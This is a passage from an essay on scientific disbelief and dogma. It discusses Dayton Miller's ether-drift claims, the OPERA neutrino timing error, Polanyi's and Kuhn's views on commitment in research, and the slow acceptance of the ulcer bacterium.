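The German physicist Max Born and Einstein reacted differently to Miller's results. The Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 15* quotes Born, who heard of the early results in 1922 and wrote that he did not believe a word of the rumour. He considered Michelson's finding "practically" a priori, or almost knowable without experiment. Einstein was more guarded, telling the editor of *Science* that experiment was the supreme judge and that he was waiting for more details. He wrote to Robert Millikan at Caltech that Miller's experiments rested on errors, and that otherwise relativity "collapses like a house of cards".

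Other physicists had specific objections to Miller's result. Arthur Eddington pointed out that the Earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of the stars. If the ether behaved differently on mountains, high-altitude observatories should have seen a different shift from those at sea level, but they did not. Emil Cohn complained that Miller would not say which motion of the solar system his results fitted. According to the Einstein Papers, Michelson thought that Miller had not varied the conditions enough.

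Some physicists were delighted by Miller's result. Wilhelm Wien, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on heat radiation, told Erwin Schrödinger that it was "the most astounding result in physics", and according to the Einstein Papers, the two men tried to organise experiments to replicate it. At Caltech, Roy Kennedy built an instrument four or five times as sensitive as Miller's and in 1926 saw no effect. Auguste Piccard took an interferometer up in a balloon and detected no motion either. By 1930 Michelson in California and Georg Joos in Jena had also failed to find Miller's effect. Nobody could say what Miller had been measuring, and most physicists lost interest.

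### What Miller had been measuring

Robert Shankland and three colleagues published a reanalysis of Miller's original data sheets in 1955. They attributed part of the effect to random scatter in readings that were very hard to make, and the rest to uneven temperatures in the hut. Temperatures were less even on Mount Wilson than in the basements where others had worked. The hut's thin walls, which Miller wanted so as not to obstruct the ether, may have contributed to the problem.

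Roberts, in *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result* (2006), thinks Shankland's team did not settle the matter, because they showed only a loose correlation with temperature and did not explain how temperature could produce such a convincing signal. Roberts found the explanation in Miller's arithmetic. In the run Miller published as a fair sample, the fringes drifted by about six widths, about a hundred times the size of the signal. Miller assumed the drift was steady within each turn, so he subtracted a straight line. He averaged the twenty turns and then averaged the first half of the turn with the second.

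This procedure keeps only patterns that repeat every half-turn, quarter-turn and so on. In a slow, irregular drift, the slower variations are larger, so the largest pattern left is the one that repeats every half-turn. An ether wind would produce a pattern with the same period, so almost any slow drift would have looked like an ether wind.

Roberts also shows that the uncertainty in each averaged point was about 0.7 of a fringe, roughly ten times the size of the wave Miller saw. When he modelled the drift properly, no signal remained, and the data allowed a wind of at most 6 km/s. Miller had written to Einstein that temperature disturbances would cancel out over thousands of readings. Averaging does shrink random errors, but it need not remove a drift that pushes successive readings in the same direction.

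A few physicists still defend the signal. *Old and new ether-drift experiments* quotes Shankland's admission that random scatter alone cannot explain it. It also points out that Miller's average on Mount Wilson agrees with the 8.4 km/s he extracted from Michelson and Morley's 1887 readings, taken in a Cleveland basement. It would be odd for temperature to produce the same figure in both places. But Roberts found the same faults of analysis in the 1887 experiment, so the agreement is weak evidence of a real ether wind.

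### Neutrinos that arrived early

OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in central Italy, built to detect neutrinos changing from one type to another. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produced the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target and aimed them through 730 km of rock. Light would cover the distance in 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos were arriving 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres.

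They put the statistical uncertainty at 6.9 nanoseconds. Possible errors in clocks, cables and distances added a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. Combining the two gives the significance:

$$\frac{60.7}{\sqrt{6.9^2+7.4^2}} \approx 6.0$$

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at 5 standard deviations. At 6, chance would produce a lead over light this large about once in a billion tries, provided that the list of possible errors is complete.

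The team had analysed the data "blind", using out-of-date calibrations so that nobody could see the answer and steer towards it, and had put in the correct ones only at the end. They published a table of every error they could think of, declined to interpret the result, and called for further checks.

One suspected source of error was the length of the proton bursts, 10,500 nanoseconds each. Nobody could tell which part of a burst a given neutrino came from, so the team had matched the overall shape of the bursts to the pattern of arrivals. CERN then sent much shorter bursts so that the team could time each neutrino separately. The team detected twenty neutrinos, which still arrived about 62 nanoseconds early.

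The fault was in an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface down to OPERA's master clock. The team had measured the delay in this fibre in 2006 and 2007, and in December 2011 they found that it had grown by 73 nanoseconds. A badly connected plug was letting too little light through, so the circuit at the far end took longer to register each pulse. The underground clock was therefore behind and recorded every neutrino as arriving too early. The clock's oscillator was also slightly fast, which had the opposite effect. After correcting for both, Adam and colleagues put the neutrinos' lead over light at 6.5 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 11.

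They could date the mistake using cosmic-ray particles that pass through both OPERA and a second detector, LVD, 160 metres away. The difference between the times recorded by the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when someone reconnected the fibre properly. All the neutrino data came from the years in between. The short bursts could not have exposed the problem, because OPERA timed them with the same badly connected fibre.

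ICARUS, another detector under the same mountain, had its own timing system. In March, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that neutrinos arrived when light would have. OPERA repeated its measurement that spring, and Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) reported in a second paper of the same title that the neutrinos' arrival time matched light's to within a few nanoseconds. By then OPERA's spokesman and its physics coordinator had resigned, after colleagues held a vote of no confidence.

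### Polanyi's three defences

Michael Polanyi, a distinguished chemist, thought that scientists routinely disregard contrary evidence and are usually right to do so. Polanyi (1952), in *The Stability Of Beliefs*, compares them with the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described in 1937. Azande consulted an oracle by giving a fowl a poison called *benge* and reading the answer from its effects. They held that the poison worked only if someone had addressed it in the proper words. Polanyi identifies three ways such a system of ideas survives evidence that an outsider would think refutes it.

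He calls one of them circularity. Believers answer an objection to one belief by relying on their other beliefs, which nobody is questioning at the time. Azande explained the failure of one mystical notion by appealing to another. Polanyi compares this to a dictionary, which explains any doubtful word with other words. If objections come one at a time, each answer seems to strengthen the whole system. Physicists could have argued in a similar circle about Miller. They could have rejected his result because Michelson and Morley had found nothing, and then cited relativity to reject his claim that Michelson and Morley had found something.

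Believers in a system also have a reserve of excuses, which Polanyi calls "epicyclical" after the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits. Evans-Pritchard listed eight explanations that Azande could give when the oracle answered yes and then no to the same question. For example, someone might have gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo, or the owners of the forest where the creeper grew might have been angry and spoiled it.

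Polanyi's scientific example is Svante Arrhenius's theory that salts and acids partly split into charged particles in water. Arrhenius's law fitted weak acids such as vinegar, but from the start it failed for common salt and sulphuric acid. For more than thirty years chemists tabulated these failures as "anomalies of strong electrolytes" and never doubted that the law governed them. Polanyi remembered being amazed when, in about 1919, he first heard someone suggest that the anomalies refuted the law. Chemists gave up the law only when they had a worked-out alternative.

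Polanyi uses the term "suppressed nucleation" for the way a rival idea fails to get started. A new idea needs many supporting facts, but people meet the facts one at a time and dismiss each because they lack the idea that would make it significant. Evans-Pritchard asked Azande what would happen if they gave a fowl the poison *benge* without speaking to the poison. They didn't know or care, and thought it would be a foolish waste of good poison.

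Polanyi thinks chemists treated H. B. Baker in much the same way. From the 1890s Baker reported that extremely thorough drying, sometimes for up to three years, could stop reactions that are normally very fast. Chemists took great interest in this until about 1930. They then dropped the subject because their new understanding of reactions made Baker's results unbelievable, although nobody had disproved them.

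Polanyi wrote that scientists select facts for attention just as Azande believers in magic do, but that science "is more often right" in doing so. He thought nobody could fully state the reasons for this without declaring a personal belief in science, which brings back the question of faith in reason.

Polanyi later used Miller to make the same point in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Dayton Clarence Miller Quotes*. He says that a layman who believed what scientists say about their own open-mindedness would have expected Miller's audience to abandon relativity immediately. Instead, they paid little attention and set the evidence aside "in the hope that it would one day turn out to be wrong". Polanyi is right that they had no explanation for the evidence, but "little attention" is hard to reconcile with a balloon flight and the repetitions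 at Caltech and in Germany.

### Should physicists have dropped relativity?

In *Betrayers of the Truth*, the journalists Broad and Wade (1983) argue against the idea that science reliably corrects itself, citing physicists' response to Miller as evidence. They say the physicists who heard Miller should have given up relativity at once, or at least treated it as provisional, as Polanyi's layman expected them to.

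In *Finding the flaw in falsifiability*, the philosopher Crease quotes them and replies that it would have been irrational to suspend Einstein's theory because of one contrary experiment. He says hundreds of other experiments agreed with Michelson and Morley, and relativity was already integrated into the rest of physics. He blames Popper's principle for encouraging the opposite view, which makes scientists who behave sensibly look like bunglers.

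Crease is right about abandoning the theory, though physicists had done only a handful of such experiments by 1925, not "hundreds". Miller also denied that the most famous of them had found no ether drift. The better argument is that relativity had succeeded elsewhere, for instance in explaining Mercury's orbit, while Miller had no theory that fitted his own data.

Popper is less clearly to blame. Kennedy, Piccard and Joos could not reproduce Miller's effect, so by Popper's rule about stray reports it did not refute relativity. Broad and Wade's milder proposal is that physicists should have treated relativity as provisional, but Popper already regarded every theory that way. They must have meant that physicists should have trusted relativity noticeably less. How much less depends on how likely it was that Miller had made a mistake, which is Dorling's calculation with the instrument in place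 of the auxiliary hypothesis.

### Justified disbelief and dogma

Miller was wrong, but that does not show that physicists were justified in disbelieving him in 1925, since they might have been lucky. What they were prepared to do about their disbelief matters more.

"There must be a mistake somewhere" sounds like one of the Zande excuses, and on its own it is just as safe from refutation. But if Miller's instrument was at fault, a better one should detect no ether wind, and anyone can test that without knowing what the fault is. Kennedy ran that test, and if he had found a wind of 10 km/s, the excuse would have been much harder to defend. Azande could have run a similar test by giving the poison without the words, but they saw no point in it.

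By this standard Einstein did fairly well. He said what would follow if Miller was right, and at the end of 1926 he cited Kennedy's and Piccard's results as grounds for rejecting Miller's claim. He also said it would be a pity to spend much money on "this shady matter". Born's remark of 1922 is much closer to dogmatism, since something known a priori needs no testing. The chemists who ignored Baker had a decent excuse, because the drying took three years and nobody can repeat every strange experiment. But they had less right to be confident than the physicists who rejected Miller after 1926.

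In September 2011, there was already some evidence against OPERA's result. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and its neutrinos reached Earth within hours of its light. If they had outrun light by as much as OPERA's seemed to, they would have arrived about four years earlier. The supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so someone who believed the result could suppose that only energetic neutrinos travel faster than light. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon made that much less plausible by calculating that such fast neutrinos would lose energy by creating electrons and positrons, and would reach Italy with much less energy than OPERA's had. By the end of the year, a physicist could reasonably be confident that there was a mistake, even without knowing that a plug was the cause.

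Miller's contemporaries could have gone further by checking whether his data were consistent. A half-turn leaves an interferometer's arms along the same lines as before, so a steady ether wind must give the same reading at opposite points of the circle. In the run that Miller printed in 1933, even after his straight-line drift is subtracted, some readings at opposite points differ by half a fringe, several times the size of his signal. Roberts needed modern methods to explain the false signal in full, but this comparison takes only simple arithmetic. Apparently nobody made it at the time, when physicists seldom put error bars on their graphs.

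Disbelief also affects which results people check. OPERA's team spent months searching for a fault because their answer was incredible. The loose fibre made the neutrinos look early, the fast oscillator made them look late, and the two errors happened to differ in size. If they had cancelled, the team would have reported that neutrinos travel at the speed of light, and probably nobody would have checked the fibre connection.

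## Kuhn's claim that dogma helps research

Physicists who disbelieved Miller and OPERA did so partly because their training had given them firm expectations about light and neutrinos. In 1961 Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian of science, argued at a symposium in Oxford that such expectations not only protect scientists from bad data but are essential to any mature science. He also argued that a community that holds them rigidly is the most likely to find out that they are wrong. His paper, "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", came out in 1963, a year after his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which contains much of the same argument.

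### What dogma is supposed to do

Kuhn began with cases of great scientists resisting new ideas. Galileo ignored Kepler's elliptical orbits, the botanist Carl Nägeli saw little in Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, John Dalton rejected Joseph Gay-Lussac's measurements of how gases combine, and Lord Kelvin resisted James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light. Kuhn thought such resistance was too common, and the scientists too able, for historians to put it down to personal weakness. He attributed it to "the dogmatism of mature science", by which he meant a deep commitment to one way of looking at nature, together with the schooling that instils it.

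Schindler's *Normal Science* summarises Kuhn's description of how scientists are taught from textbooks. Students practise on problems that closely resemble those already solved in their textbooks, and they seldom read a research paper or attempt their own research before their doctorate. In Kuhn's words, they are "neither invited nor equipped to evaluate" the tradition they are joining.

Kuhn says scientists commit themselves to a "paradigm", a theory together with its methods, instruments and model solutions. His main example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century many theories of it competed, and each explained some effects but had trouble with others. In the 1740s Benjamin Franklin treated electricity as a single fluid, of which a body could have too much or too little, and accounted for nearly all the effects then known. This let electricians stop arguing about what electricity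 was and start measuring it.

Commitment to a paradigm gives researchers problems to work on. Kuhn wrote that nature is "vastly too complex to be explored even approximately at random". Under a paradigm, scientists try to solve puzzles they expect to have a solution, and if they fail, their colleagues blame them rather than the paradigm. The puzzles also have rules, and Kuhn thought that changing Newton's law to fit the Moon's orbit broke them, much like trimming the pieces of a jigsaw. But Clairaut, one of the best mathematicians of his day, had proposed exactly that, so the rules cannot have been very strict.

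More surprisingly, Kuhn claimed that commitment to a paradigm helps to overthrow it, because people who know exactly what to expect notice when something else happens. Astronomers could detect a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit only because they had calculated the orbit precisely from Newton's law. And when the best people in a field keep failing at the same puzzle with the same tools, their colleagues eventually suspect the tools. In *Structure* Kuhn gives the example of Wilhelm Röntgen, who was studying cathode rays in 1895 when a screen some distance away began to glow. Röntgen knew his equipment well enough to be sure that the shielded tube should not make the screen glow, and he discovered X-rays by investigating why it did.

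Polanyi, whose account of how scientists protect their beliefs is close to Kuhn's, commented on the paper at Oxford. He said that it might meet opposition, but not from him, and that he had tried for years without success to draw attention to how much research depends on commitment.

Some of the evidence in Kuhn's own book counts against his claim. Surprise requires an expectation, but a firm expectation also makes a surprise easy to miss. At least one other investigator had seen the glow before Röntgen and made nothing of it. In an experiment Kuhn describes, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, a few of them impossible, such as a black four of hearts. People almost always took the impossible cards for ordinary ones. Even with forty times as long as they needed to recognise a normal card, they got more than a tenth of the impossible ones wrong.

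Kuhn also conflates having exact expectations with being unwilling to doubt them. An astronomer who suspects that Newton's law is false can calculate Mercury's orbit from it as exactly as one who is sure that it is true, and will find the same discrepancy of 43 arcseconds. Kuhn had said that some puzzles exist only for people who assume that the paradigm is valid. In *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, Rowbottom (2011) calls this an elementary mistake, because anyone can ask what would be the case *if* the paradigm were valid.

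Commitment may be necessary for perseverance, and Kuhn said that scientists sometimes need it "simply to provide adequate motivation". But people persevere with tedious work for other reasons. Rowbottom imagines a scientist who solves puzzles only to earn a reputation, so that colleagues will take his more revolutionary ideas seriously.

### London, 1965

Kuhn's talk at Oxford caused something of a stir. Lakatos heard it, and four years later he was organising a colloquium at Bedford College in London. Rowbottom reproduces part of a provisional programme for 13 July 1965, in which Popper was to chair, Kuhn was to speak on "Dogma versus Criticism", and Feyerabend was to follow with "Criticism versus Dogma". By then Kuhn had turned against the word "dogma". According to Schindler, the session was titled "Dogma and Revolution in the History of Science" until that June, when Kuhn wrote to Popper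 and Lakatos and said he would take part only if they renamed it "Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge".

Feyerabend could not come and Lakatos was too busy running the colloquium, so Watkins stepped in at short notice and read Kuhn's paper as it arrived in instalments from America. Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) published the papers in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, along with several finished only in 1969.

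Kuhn avoided the word "dogma" in his London paper but made the claim at least as strongly. He said that "the abandonment of critical discourse" marks a field's transition to a science. His test case was astrology, which Popper had excluded from science because he thought its forecasts were too vague to fail. Kuhn replied that many had failed outright. Astrologers admitted this, he said, and blamed poor tables or uncertain times of birth, much as doctors and weather forecasters explain their own failures.

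Astrologers could not learn from a failed horoscope, because the failure had too many possible causes to give them a puzzle to work on. An astronomer whose prediction went wrong could take new measurements, re-examine old ones or adjust an epicycle. Kuhn concluded that solving puzzles is a surer mark of science than testing theories. This is a good objection to Popper's account of astrology, but it shows only that scientists need failures they can work on, and they can do that work while still criticising the framework.

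### Indoctrination and religion

Popper admitted that he had been only dimly aware of normal science until Kuhn pointed it out. He accepted that it existed but thought it "a danger to science and, indeed, to our civilization". He called the normal scientist "a victim of indoctrination" who has learned a technique without asking why it works. He recalled that around 1933 the physicist Philipp Frank had complained to him about engineering students who merely wanted to "know the facts" and were uneasy with any unsettled hypothesis.

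He also denied that the scientists we remember were like this. Darwin was not a revolutionary when he described the voyage of the *Beagle*, but his account is full of new problems and competing guesses. Ludwig Boltzmann largely followed Maxwell, yet he opposed the scientific fashion of his day. Atomic theories have competed with theories of continuous matter since antiquity, so no single paradigm has ever dominated the theory of matter.

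Margaret Masterman, who worked in computer science at Cambridge, had the opposite impression. In Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, she writes that it is "crashingly obvious" to anyone who tries to do research that the work normally consists of solving puzzles by habit. She and Popper could both be right, since he was thinking of the scientists who appear in histories of science, while she was thinking of all the others.

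Watkins compared normal science with theology. A scholar who finds two biblical passages that seem to conflict is sure that the Bible, properly understood, contains no contradictions, and so looks for a reading that reconciles them. Kuhn had himself written that scientific education is probably narrower and more rigid than any other, except perhaps in orthodox theology. Watkins suggested that Kuhn saw science as the scientist's religion and a revolution as a spiritual catastrophe. Kuhn replied that he was describing only fields that try to explain natural phenomena in detail, and that it did not matter if the rest of his description also fitted theology.

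That reply keeps theology out of science, but it does not explain how a normal scientist could ever arrive at a new idea. Watkins argued that on Kuhn's account nobody could:

1. While scientists work under one paradigm, they cannot take a rival seriously.
2. They never go for long without a paradigm.
3. A new paradigm contradicts the old one.
4. So anyone who changes paradigm must do it quickly and all at once.
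5. The first person to change has nobody to learn the new paradigm from, and so must also invent it all at once.

Kuhn accepted the conclusion, having written that a new paradigm, or enough of a hint of one, can come to someone "in the middle of the night". Watkins found this barely credible. Duhem had traced the inverse-square law of gravitation, part of Kuhn's favourite paradigm, from Newton back through Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to an idea of Aristotle's. People must therefore be able to consider heretical ideas for years while the old paradigm is still dominant, so scientists' minds are not as closed as Kuhn said. Kuhn could make the weaker claim that most scientists leave rival theories alone most of the time, but then the progress he is explaining depends on the exceptions.

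### Feyerabend and the argument about strategy

Feyerabend agreed with Kuhn that scientists should stick with a promising theory in spite of difficulties, because experimenters make mistakes and a theory that conflicts with the evidence today may improve. He called this the principle of tenacity. But if scientists may set contrary facts aside, it takes a rival theory to make them give up their own, so Feyerabend added a principle of proliferation, by which scientists should keep inventing rivals. He thought that both principles should operate all the time, and not in alternating periods as Kuhn supposed.

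Feyerabend argued that scientists may need a rival theory even to recognise an anomaly. One of his examples is Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in water. The grains take their motion from the heat of the water, which contradicts the strict nineteenth-century form of the second law of thermodynamics. But nobody could measure the heat that a single grain took up, so the jiggling did not count against the law until physicists who believed in molecules calculated how large the motion should be. This is a serious problem for Kuhn's claim that commitment exposes anomalies. Kuhn himself had written that rival theories magnify anomalies, so a community that discourages rivals will miss some of them.

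Feyerabend also pointed out that Kuhn's description of puzzle-solving fits safe-breaking. A burglar takes the accepted theory of safes for granted, and if the safe stays shut, his colleagues blame him, not the theory. More worryingly, social scientists had told Feyerabend that they now knew how to turn their field into a science by restricting criticism and reducing the number of theories to one. Kuhn replied that they had badly misunderstood him. He said he had no recipe for making a field mature, and that imposing agreement would not do it.

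Kuhn's reply to his critics in Lakatos and Musgrave narrowed the dispute. He and nearly all his critics agreed that scientists work within frameworks and that revolutions replace them. Popper had said that people can break out of a framework whenever they try, and Kuhn objected that nothing can be both essential and freely dispensable. This overlooks that scientists may need some framework without needing any particular one, just as people need some language, but not a particular one, to speak. Popper pointed out that people do learn foreign languages, though Kuhn could fairly answer that this takes time and effort, and that people cannot do it "at any moment".

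Kuhn said the remaining disagreement was "exclusively on strategic grounds". The Popperians wanted scientists to look for weak points and build alternative theories at all times, while Kuhn wanted them to save this for special occasions. Every theory has many weak points, and he thought that only long and detailed work with a theory would show which of them were severe. Rowbottom complains that Kuhn never says what counts as severe, or why long use should reveal it. Long use does not solve Duhem's problem, since a failure after fifty years may still be due to an auxiliary hypothesis.

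As evidence for his strategy, Kuhn pointed to fields in which people constantly criticise fundamentals, such as philosophy and the arts, and chemistry and the study of electricity before the middle of the eighteenth century. Fields in this state have had revolutions but no clear, steady progress. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not separate the effect of commitment from the effect of having a good theory. On Kuhn's account, a field matures only when it has a theory that predicts some phenomena reliably and shows researchers how to do better. Students of electricity may have stopped quarrelling and started making progress because Franklin's theory was good.

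### Popper's useful dogmatist

In his reply to Kuhn, Popper wrote that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", since people who give in to criticism too easily never discover the real power of their theories. He said that he had always stressed this, but Rowbottom found only two earlier places in his published work, both in a book of 1963. One is a footnote missing from the original 1940 version of the essay, and Rowbottom wonders whether Popper added his remarks after learning of Kuhn's Oxford paper. Popper's 1934 book contains a related rule, that scientists should not drop a theory that has proved itself without a good reason, but they can follow that rule without being dogmatic. Lakatos called such concessions to dogmatism an "undigested anomaly" in Popper's philosophy.

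Popper insisted that the dogmatism he had in mind differed from Kuhn's. He imagined a stubborn defender surrounded by people who attack the theory, and Watkins said that such stubbornness is healthy only while others feel free to criticise. Kuhn expected nearly everyone in the field to take the theory for granted for long periods. Popper's dogmatist also has a reason to improve the theory, because there are opponents to answer, whereas Kuhn's normal scientists have none and assume the paradigm so that they can get on with other work. Alan Musgrave, who edited the colloquium volume with Lakatos, later wrote that a dogmatic attitude is fruitful only if it leads a scientist to develop the theory so that it can deal with counterarguments.

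Popper may not have needed the word "dogmatism", because scientists can suspect the auxiliary hypotheses first and be slow to give up a theory without being dogmatic about it. Rowbottom adds that dogmatism helps only when the theory is nearly right, which nobody knows in advance. But he also thinks that some people will explore a defence thoroughly only if they are determined to save the theory, so dogmatists can be useful in a way that merely cautious scientists cannot.

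### Critical groups with uncritical members

Rowbottom thinks Popper and Kuhn both went wrong by asking how one scientist should behave and then recommending the answer to everybody. A group can criticise every theory even if some of its members are dogmatic. Suppose one physicist will always defend theory $T_1$, and another will always defend $T_2$, which contradicts it. Each has good reason to look for faults in the other's theory, so both theories get criticised.

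If everyone were like this, the dispute would never end, so somebody has to judge it. The judge need not be open-minded about everything. A third physicist who is dogmatically attached to a theory $T_3$ can weigh the other two theories fairly if $T_3$ is compatible with both.

Rowbottom therefore divides the work of science into imagining new theories, solving puzzles and criticising, and divides criticism into attack, defence and evaluation. Puzzle-solvers use the theories that the evaluators approve, and their results give the attackers and defenders new material. Different people may suit different jobs. Someone good at finding faults, for example, may be bad at patient work within other people's framework.

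This answers the charge that a science with dogmatists in it must itself be dogmatic. It does less to defend Kuhn, because it works only if no assumption is shared by everyone. If all three physicists learned from the same textbook and none of them doubts what it says about space and time, nobody will challenge those claims. Kuhn described how scientific education leads a whole profession to share such assumptions. Normal science as he described it also lacks the simultaneous rival theories that Feyerabend wanted and that Rowbottom's group has.

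The scheme also leaves open how many people should do each job. Rowbottom compares the problem to chess, with a manager who places scientists on the board according to their abilities and the state of the game. Kuhn had also thought about groups. In 1969 he wrote that when even a careful choice between theories may be wrong, it is useful for scientists to choose differently, because this spreads the group's risk. In a footnote he joked about calculating the probability of each theory and assigning a matching fraction of the profession to it, an idea he considered absurd. But he welcomed such variety when scientists are choosing between theories, and did not suggest that normal science needs permanent critics of the paradigm. Philosophers have since used computer simulations to try to settle whether a few stubborn researchers help a group or mislead it.

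### Did Kuhn mean it?

Schindler denies that Kuhn thought normal science was dogmatic. "Dogmatic" and related words appear only twice in *Structure*, once about ancient Greek science and once about theology. Kuhn forbade anyone to reprint the 1963 paper. Schindler says that where Kuhn writes about people accepting theories on authority, he is describing students, who have not yet learned enough to judge.

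Schindler argues that practising scientists stay with a paradigm because they have good reasons to. Electricians adopted Franklin's theory because it explained more than its competitors did, and each further success gave them reason to expect others. Every theory has anomalies, so a scientist who dropped theories because of them would have none left, and one who stopped to examine every anomaly would seldom finish anything. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s and kept the standard model of particle physics through several failed searches before finding the particle in 2012. They knew the evidence was missing and worked hard to find it. Schindler doubts that truly uncritical scientists would look for such evidence, or ever change paradigms.

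Other readers disagree. In a chapter that Schindler quotes, Pablo Melogno (2024) argues that normal science depends on conservative thinking and on suppressing critical activity. Lakatos had already read Kuhn in much the same way in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He took Kuhn to hold that progress begins when commitment replaces criticism, and that scientists may criticise the dominant theory only in rare moments of crisis. The historian George Reisch thinks that when Kuhn gave up the word "dogma", he expressed the same idea in *Structure* with other terms, among them "rigid", "commitment" and "take for granted".

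The 1963 paper supports Melogno more than Schindler allows. Its title refers to research, and the paper describes mature *science* as dogmatic, without limiting this to the classroom. Kuhn thought the classroom mattered because its effects last. His London remark about abandoning critical discourse was also not just a flourish aimed at Popper, as Schindler suggests, since Kuhn later made much the same point more calmly when he advised reserving criticism of fundamentals for special occasions. His 1965 letters show that he disliked the word "dogma", but not that he had changed his mind about what he had used it to describe.

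Schindler is right that *Structure* contains good reasons for staying with a successful theory. But people who have good evidence for a belief still hold it dogmatically if they would keep it whether or not the evidence stayed good. In Lakatos and Musgrave, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin uses two of Newton's books to show the difference. He says physicists between 1700 and 1880 were entirely reasonable to start from the mechanics of the *Principia*, and could have challenged it at any time. But some of Newton's followers in optics, out of respect for him, went on believing that light consists of particles even after a rival theory had as much experimental support. Toulmin thinks only the second group deserves the word "dogma". He compares Kuhn's slogan that normal science rests on dogma to saying that "we are all mad really".

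Toulmin's distinction is easy to apply once a rival theory exists. Schindler's defence depends on there being no better alternative to the paradigm, but Kuhn says in *Structure* that inventing alternatives is "just what scientists seldom undertake" in normal times. The lack of a rival is a good reason to keep a theory if scientists have looked for a better one, but a much weaker reason if nobody has looked or if colleagues discourage those who try.

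## The ulcer bacterium: how a community resists a new idea

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the part of the gut just below it. In the 1970s, doctors blamed them on stomach acid, often made worse by stress, and prescribed drugs to reduce the acid. This theory served them well, and hardly anyone was looking for a better one. In the early 1980s two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall, proposed that bacteria cause most of these ulcers and that antibiotics can cure them. They were right, and in 2005 they won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

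Popular accounts blame the delay on stubborn experts, which is a poor explanation for the years after 1983 but a rather better one for the decades before. Weintraub (2010), for example, in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, describes a medical elite who were wrong about ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise".

### From Palmer's study to the Nobel Prize

Researchers had seen bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century without showing that they did any harm. In the 1910s the American bacteriologist Edward Rosenow blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but others could not reproduce his results. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in some ulcer patients, though their study was small and inconclusive.

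In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined the stomach lining of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. He used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Freedberg and Barron had already warned that a silver stain works better, in a paper Palmer cited. Marshall and three Japanese co-authors later wrote that Palmer's study "established the dogma that bacteria could not live in the human stomach".

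*Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard 1997) traces the discovery to Perth, where in 1979 Warren noticed spiral bacteria coating the inflamed stomach lining of a patient. Over the next two years he saw them in many more samples, and Marshall joined him in 1981. More than thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed, partly because the laboratory threw the plates away after two days. Over Easter 1982 the staff were too busy to check one plate, and after five days it had colonies on it.

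By then Marshall was studying 100 patients whose stomachs doctors had examined with an endoscope, a flexible viewing tube. Sixty-five had gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. According to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, the bacteria were present in every patient with a duodenal ulcer and in 80 per cent of those with a gastric (stomach) ulcer. There were only 13 duodenal cases. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's report for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions. *The Lancet* printed letters from both men that year and their full paper in 1984.

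The bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. To rule this out, Marshall drank a culture of them in 1984. In an autobiography quoted by Good Morning America (2009), he wrote that he had not expected to become as ill as he did. He had stomach pain, nausea and vomiting, and samples showed bacteria and inflammation where there had been none. He did not develop an ulcer, although the title of Weintraub's article says he did, and the Lasker Foundation reports that he seemed to recover before he took any antibiotics. He had shown, in one person, that the bacterium can inflame a healthy stomach, but he still had to show that it causes ulcers.

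The best evidence that the bacterium causes ulcers came from treatment. In 1988 Marshall and his colleagues published a double-blind trial of 100 patients with duodenal ulcers. Among patients whose ulcers had healed, ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of those who still had the bacteria and 21 per cent of those who had lost them. In 1993 a team in Vienna gave every patient an acid-reducing drug and added either antibiotics or a placebo. Ulcers returned in 8 per cent of the patients who took antibiotics and 86 per cent of those who took the placebo. In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium, by then called *Helicobacter pylori*. Not every ulcer is caused by the bacterium, and Thagard notes that aspirin and similar drugs cause about 35 per cent of gastric ulcers.

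### Did doctors take too long?

The physician Kimball Atwood argues on Science-Based Medicine, a website about medical evidence, that dogma did not hold the discovery back. Doctors had good evidence for blaming acid. Drugs that reduced it healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. The ulcers usually returned when patients stopped taking the drugs, and healed again when treatment resumed.

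Atwood also thinks nobody could have made the discovery much earlier. Doctors needed a safe way of taking samples from living stomachs, and flexible endoscopes became widely available only in the late 1970s. They also needed methods for growing bacteria that survive only in a narrow range of conditions. And they could hardly prescribe antibiotics against a germ nobody had identified, because antibiotics have side effects and each works on only some bacteria.

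The timetable supports him. No controlled trial had shown that getting rid of the bacterium keeps ulcers away until 1988, and six years later an official panel recommended the treatment. Gastroenterologists at first found the idea preposterous, as Thagard says, but he also counts more than 3,000 papers on the bacterium between 1983 and 1997. The doubters had a claim that could be tested, and people tested it, just as physicists built better interferometers because they doubted Miller.

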